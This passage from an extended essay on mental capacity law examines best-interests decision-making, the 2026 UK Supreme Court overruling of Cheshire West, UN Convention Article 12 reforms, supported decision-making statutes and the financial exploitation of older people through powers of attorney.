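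They can prevail even when the patient's life is at stake. In 2015 Jackson heard another amputation case, that of Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness and a severely infected foot. He did not want the operation, though he would soon die without it. Unlike JB, he lacked the capacity to refuse. Jackson visited him in hospital and decided that amputating against his will would not be in his best interests.

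JB and Mr B both kept their legs, but only JB's refusal was final, and she didn't have to give anyone a reason for it. Mr B's refusal was one consideration among several, and another judge might have weighed them differently. A small difference in how an assessor views someone's reasoning can therefore determine whether her wish is decisive or only one factor in the decision. Coggon and Kong argue in *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021) that the Act's tolerance of unwise decisions cannot be reconciled with its best-interests principle. The first principle applies to people with capacity and the second to people without it, but defending the Act on this basis requires a reliable line between the two groups, and JB's psychologist drew that line in two different places on the same day.

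### The Act in practice

Care workers, nurses, social workers and relatives make most decisions under the Act, and few reach a judge. In 2014 a House of Lords committee reported on how well they were applying it, after receiving 216 submissions and hearing more than 40 witnesses. It found that the Act was good but that many of the people who were supposed to apply it did not know about it (UK Parliament, *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords*, 2014).

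*Good Act, Poor Implementation* (Bartlett, 2014), by the committee's specialist adviser, reports little sign of the help with decisions that the Act requires. It also describes staff assessing capacity when they saw a risk, or when someone became violent or difficult, and often taking "best interests" in its everyday or clinical sense. Although the Act requires consultation, professionals left relatives out of the discussion, particularly relatives who disagreed with them.

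The presumption of capacity was meant to stop professionals from overriding people, but some providers also used it to excuse neglect. They gave people poor care, or none, on the grounds that those people had agreed to it and had the capacity to agree. The committee found this especially evident where the person's choice saved the provider money.

These findings rest on evidence that people chose to submit, and nobody was collecting systematic data on most of the Act. Most of the evidence concerned care and medical treatment, while most of the Court of Protection's work is about property and money. The committee warned against assuming that the Act was working well in sectors the evidence didn't cover. It wanted an independent body to oversee the Act, because no part of government was responsible for putting the Act into practice.

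The committee's harshest criticism was of the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which apply when a care home or hospital confines someone who cannot consent. The safeguards provide two independent assessors, a representative for the person and a route to court. The committee thought that tens of thousands of people were confined without them. Less than a week after its report, the Supreme Court widened the safeguards' reach in a case called Cheshire West. The judges held that people who lack the capacity to agree to their living arrangements are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave, even if they seem content.

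The new test was easy to apply and covered many people. Walker's *Rule of law* (2026), an International Bar Association article, reports that England had 13,000 cases in 2013-14, ten times as many the year after, and 364,900 applications in 2024-25. Parliament passed a replacement for the safeguards in 2019, but its main provisions were still not in force in April 2026.

### The Supreme Court's change of course

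On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue guidance under which people who lack the capacity to decide where they live could still consent to living there, by expressing wishes that go beyond acquiescence. The region's Attorney General asked whether this would breach the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. The seven judges held unanimously that it would not.

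Their central point was that "valid consent" to confinement differs from mental capacity. Someone who fails the statutory test can still give or withhold consent if she is aware enough of her surroundings to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy there. Assessors must now look at her whole situation, including the type, length and effects of the restrictions, how normal the setting is, and whether she objects. The moral reason, according to a passage of the judgment in the University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy*, is that respecting the choices of people with impaired understanding, where possible, is part of respecting their dignity.

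The ruling gives legal effect to what disabled people want, but three charities that took part in the case opposed it. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They object that a person who consents loses the safeguards. Oliver Lewis, the barrister who represented them, told Walker that staff may misread people who don't communicate in speech. He also feared that people would appear to consent because someone had pressured them or they were afraid to upset the person they depended on.

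Suppose a care home resident is calm and smiling whenever the manager is in the room, and the manager reports that she likes living there. Under the old test, outside assessors would still have come to see her. Now her apparent contentment may be a reason for nobody to come. The judges wrote that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, in a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. They also acknowledged that carers can overuse or abuse sedatives, restraints and electronic monitoring even in a person's own home. But someone has to raise the doubt, and that often falls to the staff whose work the safeguards exist to check.

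The old system also had problems: it sent assessors to contented people in ordinary homes, and local authorities could not keep up with the applications. The ruling took effect at once, and the first government guidance was brief, so it is too early to know how many people will lose an outside review they needed.

### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities came into force in 2008, three years after Parliament passed the Act. Article 12 of the convention requires governments to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they need to use it. It also requires safeguards against abuse that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", exclude conflicts of interest and undue influence, and include regular review by an independent authority. The article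 does not mention best interests. It also does not expressly forbid substitute decision-makers, and much of the later argument comes from that omission.

In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention read the article as banning both tests like England's and decisions based on best interests. It objected that people apply such tests in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities. It also objected that the tests rely on the assumption that the inner workings of the human mind can be measured, and that anyone who fails is denied a basic right. The committee said that adding supported decision-making is not enough if a government keeps guardianship.

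Both objections have some support in the English evidence. The psychologist gave contradictory opinions within a day, so the assessment was not very reliable. On discrimination, the functional part of the test is neutral, but hardly anyone applies it to people without a diagnosis. A man with no psychiatric history who refuses an amputation out of dread will probably have a second conversation with the surgeon, whereas JB went through four months of assessments and a court case. The statute itself makes this distinction by requiring an impairment.

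Removing that requirement could make the law fairer, but it would also extend the burden beyond disabled people, because any adult who could not follow a complicated explanation might lose the power to decide. The committee would avoid this by abolishing the functional test too. Everyone would then keep the power to decide, including people who cannot understand the decision, and their protection would have to come from the support they receive.

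### Three hard cases for will and preferences

Sometimes nobody can discover what a person wants. A man may arrive at hospital unconscious, with no papers or visitors, or a woman may have had such profound brain damage from birth that her family disagrees about whether she recognises them. The committee's fallback, the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, works when there is something to interpret, such as old letters, habits, or a face that relaxes when music plays. For the unconscious man there is nothing, so whoever decides will have to assume that he wants what most people want, which is to survive and not to suffer. A guardian acting in his best interests would start with the same two aims.

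Others want incompatible things. JB signed a form agreeing to an amputation above the knee, and at other times refused any amputation. Because she had capacity, she could change her mind until the moment of the operation, and her latest answer would count. If she had been unable to understand the operation, someone else would have had to choose between the signature and the refusals. A supporter could have cited the form to argue for surgery, or her horror of it to argue against, and claimed either way to be following her will. The standard excludes some decisions, such as sedating someone for an operation she has never agreed to, but where the evidence is mixed, it leaves considerable power with whoever interprets that evidence.

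In the third case, the wish is clear but it came from the supporter. The committee recognises that people who rely on others for support may be at greater risk of undue influence, and it lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs. Many supporters who shape a decision show none of these signs. When Masterman-Lister was considering an offer of £70,000 to settle his claim, he wrote his solicitor a letter with three sensible questions. His father later testified to having largely dictated it. His father was delighted with the final offer of £76,000, and Masterman-Lister, who was much less keen, accepted it after thinking about it overnight.

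Nothing suggests that the father did anything but help, and a son with a head injury might well want a parent beside him. But the letter would look the same if the father had wanted the money for himself. A capacity test does not solve this problem either, because a person can understand, retain and weigh information that all comes from one side. English law also has a doctrine of undue influence, which covers abuses of trust as well as threats. In 2012 the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges can also protect adults who have capacity but cannot decide freely because someone else is coercing them. That case concerned an elderly couple whose son was accused of bullying them, partly to get their house. The orders restrained the son and left his parents' right to decide intact, so the UN committee could presumably accept them.

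### Peru, Colombia and Ireland

Peru's Legislative Decree 1384 of September 2018 went further than any earlier reform. It recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults and ended the court procedure for declaring them incapable. They can appoint a supporter before a notary or a judge and limit the supporter's role. The supporter can act in their name only if they grant that power. If someone cannot express their will even after real efforts to communicate, a judge may appoint a supporter and authorise them to represent the person according to the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. The decree also kept a category of restricted capacity, which includes spendthrifts, people addicted to drugs or alcohol, and people in a coma who had not already named a supporter.

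Colombia's Law 1996 followed in August 2019. It bans new declarations of incapacity and lets people make support agreements before a notary or at a conciliation centre. These agreements last up to five years. Judges can also assign support. When a disabled person is unable to express their will by any means, someone else can ask for this, and the judge may authorise the supporter to act for them. People who were already under an order regained full capacity only after a court had reviewed their case, and the law allowed three years for those reviews, starting in 2021.

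So both countries kept court-appointed decision-makers for disabled people, but narrowed the circumstances in which a judge can appoint one and changed the standard the appointee must follow. A Peruvian with Down's syndrome who can express her wishes by any means no longer risks losing all her rights because a relative has gone to court. For someone who cannot communicate at all, the new arrangement is harder to distinguish in practice from a well-run guardianship.

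Ireland kept a functional test and built a graded system on it. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force only in April 2023, replacing a wardship system based on the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act 1871. The Irish test covers the same four abilities as the English one but does not require an impairment. Those who act under the law must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's past and present will and preferences. The Act's guiding principles do not use the phrase "best interests".

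If the widow lived in Cork and her memory were beginning to fail, she could appoint a decision-making assistant to collect the survey and the tax figures and explain them, but she alone would decide whether to sell. If she could no longer decide even with that help, but could decide jointly with someone she trusted, perhaps her daughter, she could make a co-decision-making agreement, and the two would decide and sign together. The daughter would have to go along with her mother's wishes unless serious harm to someone was reasonably foreseeable. A court could appoint a decision-making representative to act for her only if co-decision-making would not work either, and the representative's powers would be limited to what she needed. A public body, the Decision Support Service, keeps a register of co-decision-making agreements and supervises the people who hold these roles.

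Court-appointed representatives have so far been much more common than registered co-decision-makers, partly because of the transition from wardship. More than 2,000 adults were wards when the law took effect, and the courts had to discharge each of them, often appointing a representative when they did. A co-decision-making agreement also requires a person who can still decide with help and a trusted companion who will accept paperwork and supervision. Families in that position may carry on helping informally instead. The low numbers therefore do not show that co-decision-making has failed, but a court order is still the usual formal arrangement.

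These differences between countries cause trouble when someone with a guardian owns a flat abroad. A regulation on the protection of adults, proposed by the European Commission in 2023, was still under negotiation in 2026. It would settle which country's courts and laws apply, require member states to recognise one another's measures, and create a European certificate that a representative could show to a foreign bank. Each country would keep its own capacity law. Disability organisations have objected that a full guardianship order made in one country could take effect in another that has abolished such orders.

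### Abolished or renamed?

The UN committee's opponents think substitute decision-making will always be needed as a last resort. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances and with safeguards. Freeman and colleagues, a group of mostly psychiatric and legal experts, argued in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that the committee's reading would harm the people it was meant to help, by endangering their rights to health, liberty, justice and even life. For example, a person with severe psychosis might go untreated because nobody could override a refusal he would later regret.

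The narrower charge, that substitute decision-making is sometimes just renamed as support, is the stronger of the two. When a supporter in Lima signs a contract for a man who has never been able to communicate a wish, the supporter has made the decision. Calling this support may do harm, because people watch a substitute more closely than a helper. The English ruling of 2026 raises a similar concern because it relabelled some people's contentment as consent, and that label affects whether anyone independent visits them.

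The committee's defenders can reply that the new name brings new duties. A supporter bound by the widow's will and preferences cannot sell her house merely because the flat is safer, if she has made it clear that she would rather take the risk. The committee's original 2014 definition gave substitute decision-making three features: a person loses legal capacity, someone else can impose the decision-maker, and the decision-maker follows an objective view of the person's best interests. At least the third is missing when a judge appoints a supporter who truly follows the person's will.

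They also argue from experience that as long as guardianship is available, busy officials will use it, and support will remain an aspiration. English law has required help with decisions since 2007, but the Lords found little of it. In Chicago, nearly all the guardianships that hospitals sought were unlimited, although judges could have limited them. Keeping substitute decision-makers for rare cases is reasonable in principle, but in both places their use became routine. However, the Lords blamed ignorance and a lack of leadership, which weakens this argument. A country that abolishes guardianship without paying for support could end up with the same neglect under a better statute.

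Judging by Peru and Colombia, a country can stop declaring disabled people incapable, but it cannot eliminate cases where one person has to decide for another, and neither country tried to. People still disagree about how many such cases there should be and how closely somebody should supervise the person who decides. Supervision matters more than the committee's critics or defenders usually acknowledge, because a supporter who interprets a silent man's wishes has at least as much room for error and self-interest as a guardian who files accounts.

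The decision-by-decision test offers people who rely on AI a way to keep control without knowing as much as the adviser. The widow can treat the sale of her house, the choice of funds and a standing permission for the adviser to move her money as separate decisions. For each, the test is whether she can say, after an explanation in plain language, what will happen if she agrees, refuses or does nothing. If she can do this for the sale but not for the standing permission, she has a reason to refuse or limit that permission without giving up the rest. She doesn't need to reproduce the forecast of care costs. But the test doesn't establish whether the explanation is true, and a false one can be as easy to understand as a true one. JB's judge heard from two psychiatrists who disagreed and a surgeon from outside the case, whereas the widow may have only the adviser's own account.

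## Supported decision-making agreements

A supported decision-making agreement is a document in which a disabled adult names a supporter and lists the decisions they want help with. People can ask a friend for advice without one, so the agreement is useful mainly with outsiders, such as a bank clerk who would otherwise refuse to discuss an account in front of the supporter.

### The Texas form

Texas became the first US state to give these agreements legal force when its legislature passed the *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015). The Act is for disabled adults who need help with daily decisions but do not count as incapacitated under guardianship law. The adult and the supporter must sign without coercion or undue influence, in front of a notary or two witnesses aged 14 or older. No doctor or judge takes part, and the Act does not require anyone to register the agreement or review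 it later.

The Act contains a form that every agreement must broadly follow. The adult answers yes or no on the form to help in three areas, which are food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and money. If the widow answered yes only to money, her daughter could use the agreement at the bank but not at the doctor's. The supporter may help to collect information, explain the options and pass on the decision in the areas the adult chose. The adult also signs the statement "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me." The information can include medical, financial and school records if they bear on a decision that the agreement covers. The supporter must keep these records confidential.

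Supporters in Texas must act loyally, in good faith and without self-interest, and must avoid conflicts of interest. Sometimes the supporter is also the best person to provide paid care. Since 2017, the adult has been able to name someone else to help plan that care.

A bank or doctor who receives a copy "shall rely on the agreement", and nobody can sue, prosecute or discipline them for relying on it in good faith. A doctor would presumably have to let the daughter sit in and explain the treatment to her mother, but only her mother could consent. Anyone who knows of the agreement and has cause to believe that the supporter is abusing, neglecting or exploiting the adult must report it to the state. Either side can end the agreement. It also ends if the state's protective services find such mistreatment, if a court holds the supporter criminally liable for it, or if the adult gets a guardian.

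### British Columbia's lower threshold

British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) is almost two decades older than Texas's law and covers people whom Texas would leave to guardianship. Someone can sign a standard agreement even if she cannot make a contract or manage her health care or everyday finances. Whoever assesses her must consider all relevant factors, such as whether she communicates a wish for a representative, shows preferences and can express approval or disapproval of other people, knows that the representative may make choices that affect her, and trusts the representative.

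Someone who cannot make a contract can still make a supported decision-making agreement. Largent and Peterson (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making in the United States and Abroad*, defend the general idea on the grounds that choosing a helper is mostly a matter of trust, which is familiar to nearly everyone, whereas consenting to medical treatment may require some grasp of technical details. The English judge in *White v Fell* also distinguished the ability to find a suitable adviser from the ability to understand the advice. The weakness of the argument is that dishonest relatives can exploit this trust.

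The agreement with the lower threshold also gives the helper more power. A representative may help the adult make decisions, or make them for her, about personal care, most health care, legal matters and routine finances, including investments. Under a standard agreement, the representative cannot refuse treatment the adult needs to stay alive or physically restrain her when she objects. An adult who understands the nature and consequences of a broader agreement can also grant those powers.

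The representative must follow the adult's current wishes if it is reasonable to do so. If it is not, the representative turns first to the wishes she expressed while capable, then to her known beliefs and values, and last to her best interests. The widow's representative would therefore have to start with her request to live with her sister on the coast, but would have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether following it is reasonable.

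The Act bars paid carers and care-home staff from serving as representatives, unless they are the adult's child, parent or spouse. If the agreement covers money, the adult must usually also name a monitor. If the monitor resigns or dies, the representative's authority stops until someone else takes over or a court decides that no monitor is necessary. But a spouse can act without a monitor, and anyone aged 19 or over who is willing and able can be the monitor, including a friend of the representative.

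### Jenny Hatch and the spread of the idea

Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down's syndrome, lived independently in Hampton, Virginia, until a car hit her on her bicycle. Her estranged mother and her stepfather then asked a court for full, permanent guardianship, arguing that she had poor judgement about her health, safety and living arrangements. The court found her incompetent and appointed an organisation as her temporary guardian. According to Largent and Peterson, the organisation put her in a group home, limited whom she could see and had her work in a supervised workplace for disabled adults.

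Hatch argued that she did not need a guardian. Her lawyers started from *Olmstead v. L.C.*, a 1999 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that states must, under certain conditions, let disabled people live in the community instead of an institution. She argued that losing the chance to live, work and mix with others in the community was the same kind of discrimination as in that case. In August 2013 the court refused her mother and stepfather's petition. It made two of her friends, Jim Talbert and Kelly Morris, her guardians for one year with limited powers, with the goal of moving to supported decision-making afterwards.

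This was one of the first times an American court formally ordered supported decision-making, and advocates have used the ruling as a template in later cases. However, Hatch still spent another year under guardianship, and the solution depended on two friends being willing to take the job.

Older people can take the same route, though few have. Whitlatch and Diller, in *Supported Decision-Making*, describe a woman they call Dolores, a former government translator in Washington, D.C., who fell behind with her rent in 2015. Her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed a guardian or conservator, and she agreed in order to keep her home. In October 2018 she became the first older person in the District to replace both guardianship and conservatorship with supported decision-making. Guardianship is a drastic response to unpaid rent. British Columbia's Act forbids a similar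 demand, since nobody may require an adult to have a representation agreement in order to receive a good or service.

Ten states and the District of Columbia had laws recognising these agreements in March 2021, and by late 2024 the number of states had risen to 18. The Center for Public Representation's *State Supported Decision Making Laws and Court Decisions* counts at least 40 states whose laws refer to supported decision-making, but some of these laws only require courts to consider it before appointing a guardian. Legislators in Massachusetts first introduced a bill on these agreements in 2019, and its latest version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to supported decision-making agreements for certain adults* (2025), was still before the House in August 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has set up a working group whose tasks include finding ways to protect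 people from their supporters' conflicts of interest.

### Whom the statutes protect

Nina Kohn, an American law professor, thinks supported decision-making could transform disabled people's lives, but that most of the statutes about it make things worse. She reviewed the earliest statutes in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (2021) and found that they typically gave disabled people one new right, to have their supporters keep their information confidential. People could already use support, and the statutes gave them no right to make a bank accept their decisions. Texas went further than the others by making supporters fiduciaries.

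Supporters and third parties gained more. Alaska, Delaware and Nevada let a supporter enforce the person's decision without involving the person again. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps bringing it up until the person, after quarrelling with the friend, says he doesn't want to see him any more. The supporter can then block the friend's calls and turn him away. The person and his friend might have made up within a week, but the decision stands until the person thinks to reverse it.

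Ending an agreement can also be hard. Alaska requires two witnesses or a notary, and formal notice to the supporter, which may be more than someone with a severe disability can manage. The immunity for banks and doctors gives them little reason to question what a supporter tells them. Kohn compares the danger to that of powers of attorney, but notes that people can sign these agreements without passing a capacity test and that in most states the supporter is not a fiduciary. She adds that the statutes omit checks that reformers spent decades adding to guardianship, such as minimum standards for a guardian's character and training.

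Advocates reply that without immunity, banks and doctors would keep refusing to deal with disabled people for fear of lawsuits. The formal powers also help people whose speech strangers cannot understand, because someone has to communicate their decisions to others. Some advocates oppose fiduciary duties for supporters because they expect the duties to deter friends and relatives, who are usually unpaid. They also point out that isolation makes exploitation easier, so a person with several supporters may be safer than a person with none. Some guardians also steal, despite court supervision. The Texas court system reports that exploring alternatives to guardianship has reduced applications for it.

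Kohn has the stronger argument about enforcement. A law could let a supporter relay what a hard-to-understand person says without also letting the supporter act on what that person said last month. Neither side has much evidence about exploitation. Kohn infers the risk from the wording of the statutes, and the advocates' fear that fiduciary duties would drive supporters away is also a guess. Her proposals include forbidding courts to remove a person's right to decide when support would be enough, making it easier to authorise others to see personal information, and building public systems of support. These would help people like Dolores without giving supporters any new power over them.

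One of the most telling objections she reports came from a woman with an intellectual disability. The woman feared that if her state adopted such a law, doctors and others would be less willing to listen to her and would expect her to bring a supporter.

### What researchers have measured

*Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, 2013) found almost no evidence on how people and their supporters reach decisions, how the relationship affects the person, or how good the decisions are. Some preliminary data suggest that people with agreements feel happier and more confident. Those gains are worthwhile, especially for someone who has spent years under other people's control, but a person can feel confident about a decision that someone else has steered.

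The largest body of research comes from mental health care. *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviews 140 articles, published between 2008 and October 2023, about helping patients take part in planning their own treatment. The help came from a person or a digital tool, and often took the form of a plan for what should happen in a crisis. This category is broader than agreements with a supporter the patient has chosen, so the results apply only indirectly to the Texas and British Columbia laws.

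The results also depend on whether a study had a control group. All three studies that compared patients' depression before and after the help found significant improvement, but the six with a control group found no significant difference. People often enter treatment when they are at their worst and would improve somewhat anyway, so the controlled studies deserve more weight, although some had problems such as poor implementation. Only one of seven controlled studies found a better quality of life. Results were better for general psychiatric symptoms, which improved significantly in 8 of 13 studies, six of them with control groups, and two of three controlled studies found that patients felt more empowered. Francis and colleagues conclude that the help can improve some outcomes, which is fair, but better health does not show whether the patients made the decisions themselves.

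*Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on people with intellectual disabilities. Of these, 69 were purely qualitative, and only 11 were specifically about supported decision-making. The adults in these studies wanted to make decisions and wanted help with them. Some in advocacy groups became more confident about stating their preferences at planning meetings.

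Research on actual conversations was less encouraging. Antaki and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found support workers who ignored their clients' suggestions, guided them to a particular answer, or offered a choice while already going ahead with one of the options. In a survey by Ledger and colleagues, parents and staff reported using supported decision-making for choices about contraception, yet the adult concerned rarely made the final decision. Most of those respondents would presumably still have said on a questionnaire that they supported the person's decisions.

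Research from Israel and Australia leaves the same gap. Israeli parents told researchers that supported decision-making was unrealistic because their adult children could not make their own decisions. The adult children were also unsure about it, but they liked the idea of discussing options and being included. Three of the papers in the review by Casey and colleagues dealt with the Australian La Trobe framework, a programme that trains people to use supported decision-making in daily life. Whitlatch and Diller look to projects in Israel and Australia for experience with age-related decline, because the older people in American pilots have mostly had lifelong intellectual or developmental disabilities.

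*Project DECIDE, part II* (Florack, Abele and colleagues, 2023) reports a small German trial of whether support restores capacity in people with dementia. Of the 30 participants with Alzheimer's disease, 14 received help such as keyword lists and plainer language. They understood the information better than the other 16, with a standardised effect of 0.58, usually considered medium. However, their overall capacity to consent did not improve to a clinically relevant degree, because consent also requires reasoning about the information. Florack and colleagues therefore designed a trial with 80 people to test whether participants reason better at home than in a memory clinic.

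Studies often measure satisfaction and confidence, partly because a questionnaire can capture them. To find exploitation, researchers would need bank records as well as what the supporter tells them. To learn who really decided, they would have to ask the person what she wanted without the supporter present, then see whose view prevailed when the two disagreed. The quality of a decision is harder to judge. A sale that loses money may be right for the widow if she wants to live on the coast, so her bank balance is a poor measure of how well her supporter has done.

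### When support has to grow

Much of the writing about supported decision-making focuses on people with stable disabilities. A young woman with an intellectual disability may need much the same help at 35 as she did at 25, and she can learn from experience how far to trust her supporter. But someone with Alzheimer's disease will need more help every year while becoming less able to judge their supporter.

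Largent and Peterson developed a three-step model of support with their colleague Jason Karlawish. The person and her supporters first identify the areas of life in which she needs and wants help, then decide what kind of help she should have, and finally write an agreement. Soon after a diagnosis, the widow might ask for help with money and housing but not with her health or friendships. Her daughter would come to meetings with the estate agent, write a one-page summary and read it to her again on the day she has to decide. As the illness advances, the two of them would return to the first step and widen the agreement.

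The difficulty is that the widow has to agree each time that she needs more help, when she is less able to tell whether she does and more dependent on the person proposing it. If her daughter always proposes more help and the widow always accepts, the daughter is in effect setting the limits of her own role.

Good support can turn into substitution without the daughter's motives changing. Too many options easily overwhelm people with dementia, and *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* lists narrowing them down among the methods that work. Suppose the daughter starts by explaining all five flats on the market. A year later she shows her mother the best two. The year after that, she describes one flat and asks whether it sounds nice, and her mother says yes. Each step was a reasonable response to her mother's condition, but by the end the daughter is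 choosing the flat. Kohn notes that supporters shape decisions even when they don't mean to, through the information they think relevant and the options they consider realistic.

This is more likely when decisions are rushed, since explanations take longer as dementia advances. *Priorities for supported decision-making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* (Sussman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions with three people with dementia and eight relatives. They stressed the need for time and the harm done by pressure to decide at once, and they named moving home as one of the decisions that mattered most to them. Both subjects were largely missing from the 55 articles that the researchers had reviewed. The widow's family would probably recognise this omission too, though eleven people are too few to represent everyone with dementia.

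Writers on dementia generally accept that support must end at some point. *A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of people living with dementia and their relatives, proposes a spectrum of support that continues until nobody can establish what the person wants, or until following those wishes would put someone at unreasonable risk. After that, supporters take a more active role. The study also calls for continuous monitoring, because otherwise the supporter alone would judge when that point had come.

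The statutes handle this moment badly. In Texas, loss of capacity does not end an agreement. Unless someone terminates it or a court appoints a guardian, banks can still read in the agreement that the widow makes her own decisions when she no longer can, and they are still immune if they rely on it in good faith. British Columbia's Act is clearer, because the adult authorises the representative at the outset both to help and to decide, and that authority continues if she later loses the capacity to grant it. But the Act does not require the representative to announce the change from helping to deciding. It does require an agreement that takes effect only when a certain event occurs to specify who will confirm the event and how. The widow could use this provision to name a doctor or friend who must confirm that she can no longer decide before her daughter begins to decide for her.

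People of sound mind can come to rely on an AI adviser in the same gradual way. The widow might first ask the adviser to explain a surveyor's report, later ask it for a shortlist of flats, and eventually sign for whichever flat it puts first. Part of the attraction is that the advice helps. *Decision-Making Support for People With Alzheimer’s Disease* cites research in which healthy people made better financial decisions under risk when they had an expert's advice. Most areas of their brains also responded less strongly than without it, perhaps because the advice had spared them the work of valuing the options. After a dementia diagnosis, a family at least knows that the balance will shift, but a healthy woman with an improving adviser gets no such warning. She could test her reliance on it by writing down which flat she would choose, and why, before she looks at the recommendation. If she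 can no longer do this after a year, the adviser is doing more than supporting her decisions.

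## Powers of attorney and the financial exploitation of older people

The widow can act before her daughter's help quietly turns into control. While she still has capacity, she can sign a power of attorney, which authorises her daughter to act for her without court involvement. American law calls the daughter her agent, and she does not have to be a lawyer.

The document gives the daughter authority over the widow's property but no ownership of it. The widow can still spend her own money and can revoke the power whenever she likes. But the bank will accept the daughter's signature in place of hers. Depending on the wording, the daughter may be able to empty the savings account, sell the shares or mortgage the house.

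Traditionally, this authority ended when the person who granted it lost capacity, which made it useless to anyone planning for dementia. Legislators therefore created the durable power of attorney, which remains in force after capacity is lost. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that more than half of the American states have adopted, every power is durable unless the person granting it specifies otherwise in the document. But revoking a power also requires capacity. Once the widow can no longer follow her bank statements, she probably can't revoke her daughter's authority either, and her daughter can still sign for her.

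Nobody else takes over the widow's role as supervisor. The daughter must act loyally and keep records, but under the model law she has to show them only if ordered to by a court or asked by the widow, her guardian or another fiduciary acting for her, a public agency responsible for protecting her or, after her death, her executor. A worried relative can ask a court to review what the daughter has done, but there may be no such relative, or they may not know about the power of attorney. A guardian, by contrast, has to file accounts with the court, though the court may not read them carefully.

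Many families will find this a reasonable trade-off, because a power of attorney is cheap and private and the widow chooses her own agent. But her safety depends almost entirely on that choice and on who else is close enough to notice a theft.

### Barbara Lieberman and A Better Choice

Barbara Lieberman was a leading specialist in elder law in Atlantic County, New Jersey, where she gave seminars to older people on wills and end-of-life affairs. CBS News' *Prominent New Jersey attorney sentenced for scamming elderly* reports that she was also a court-appointed guardian and that her group stole $3.8 million from 16 people over ten years. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Owner of Senior Care Company Sentenced to 12 Years in State Prison* (2016) gives a lower total of more than $2.7 million from 12 people between 2003 and 2012. That total covers what Lieberman stole with two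 sisters, Jan Van Holt and Sondra Steen, which probably explains the difference.

Van Holt usually found the victims. She was a caseworker for the county's Adult Protective Services from 2002 until it dismissed her in December 2007, and five of the 12 victims first met her through that job. Her company, A Better Choice, offered to do household chores, drive people to appointments, pay bills and help balance a cheque book. She approached people who had substantial assets and, typically, no immediate family.

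Once someone accepted, Steen usually became their main carer, and Lieberman did the legal work, preparing a power of attorney and a will. The group forged some of the powers of attorney and obtained others under false pretences. They added their own names to the client's bank accounts or moved the money to new accounts they controlled, and cashed in any shares. The ABA Journal's *Elder law attorney accused of stealing from clients and estates takes plea* reports that, according to prosecutors, Lieberman and Van Holt took out a $195,000 reverse mortgage on the home of a 94-year-old.

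The group kept paying its victims' living expenses, sometimes with money taken from another victim. Victims whose bills were paid and whose shopping arrived had little reason to suspect anything. The thefts could continue after a victim's death, because the wills typically made Lieberman or Van Holt the executor. The wills named as beneficiaries either Steen or people with little connection to the victim, who never received anything. By the time a judge sentenced Lieberman in March 2015, all but one of the victims had died.

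To an outsider, one of these clients would have appeared to have several protections. A caseworker from the agency that investigates abuse had taken an interest in her, a respected lawyer had drawn up her documents, a carer saw her regularly, and an executor would eventually review her accounts. Some of the money passed through Lieberman's client trust account, which lawyers must keep to safeguard clients' funds. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General found that Lieberman wrote cheques from that account to herself, to both sisters and to William Price, another protective-services caseworker. Price admitted stealing $125,000 from a couple he had met through his work. Susan Hamlett, an aide at A Better Choice, admitted conspiring to steal more than $100,000 from one elderly woman.

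Adding people helps only if they would fail independently. Suppose one professional in ten would go along with a theft. Three professionals chosen independently would all do so about one time in a thousand. If the first one chooses the other two, and a dishonest one chooses accomplices, the risk is again about one in ten. Lieberman's clients were in roughly this position, since she and Van Holt referred clients to each other and Van Holt's sister provided the care. The model law's list of people who can demand an agent's records would have helped them little, because the clients didn't know anything was wrong and the executor was one of the thieves.

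The State Police learned of the case from outside the group, when New Jersey's Office of the Public Guardian referred one victim's affairs to them. By then the thefts had gone on for about a decade. Van Holt received twelve years in prison, and Lieberman and Steen received ten each. Lieberman also gave up her law licence and $3 million in assets, which the state intended to use for restitution.

### How common it is, and who does it

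Conspiracies like this one are probably rare, but ordinary exploitation is not. *Under the Radar* (Lachs, Berman and colleagues, 2011), a study of elder abuse in New York State, surveyed 4,156 people aged 60 or over by telephone. It asked about specific events, such as someone stealing their money or tricking them into signing over a power of attorney. About 4% reported serious financial exploitation in the previous year. The researchers also collected the cases that agencies in the state knew about, and found just under one per 1,000 older people. On those figures, about 44 people were exploited for every one whose case reached an agency.

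That ratio is a rough guide, because it compares what people reported by telephone with agency files, and some incidents may have been too minor to record. The rate also depends on how researchers count. In *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014) analysed the New York interviews and found a one-year rate of 2.7%. In a national telephone survey of 5,777 older Americans, Acierno and colleagues (2010) found that 5.2% had recently suffered financial abuse by a relative. A plausible range is therefore about 3 to 5% a year. The figure may be higher for people with dementia, who often can't take part in a telephone survey and may not know that money is missing.

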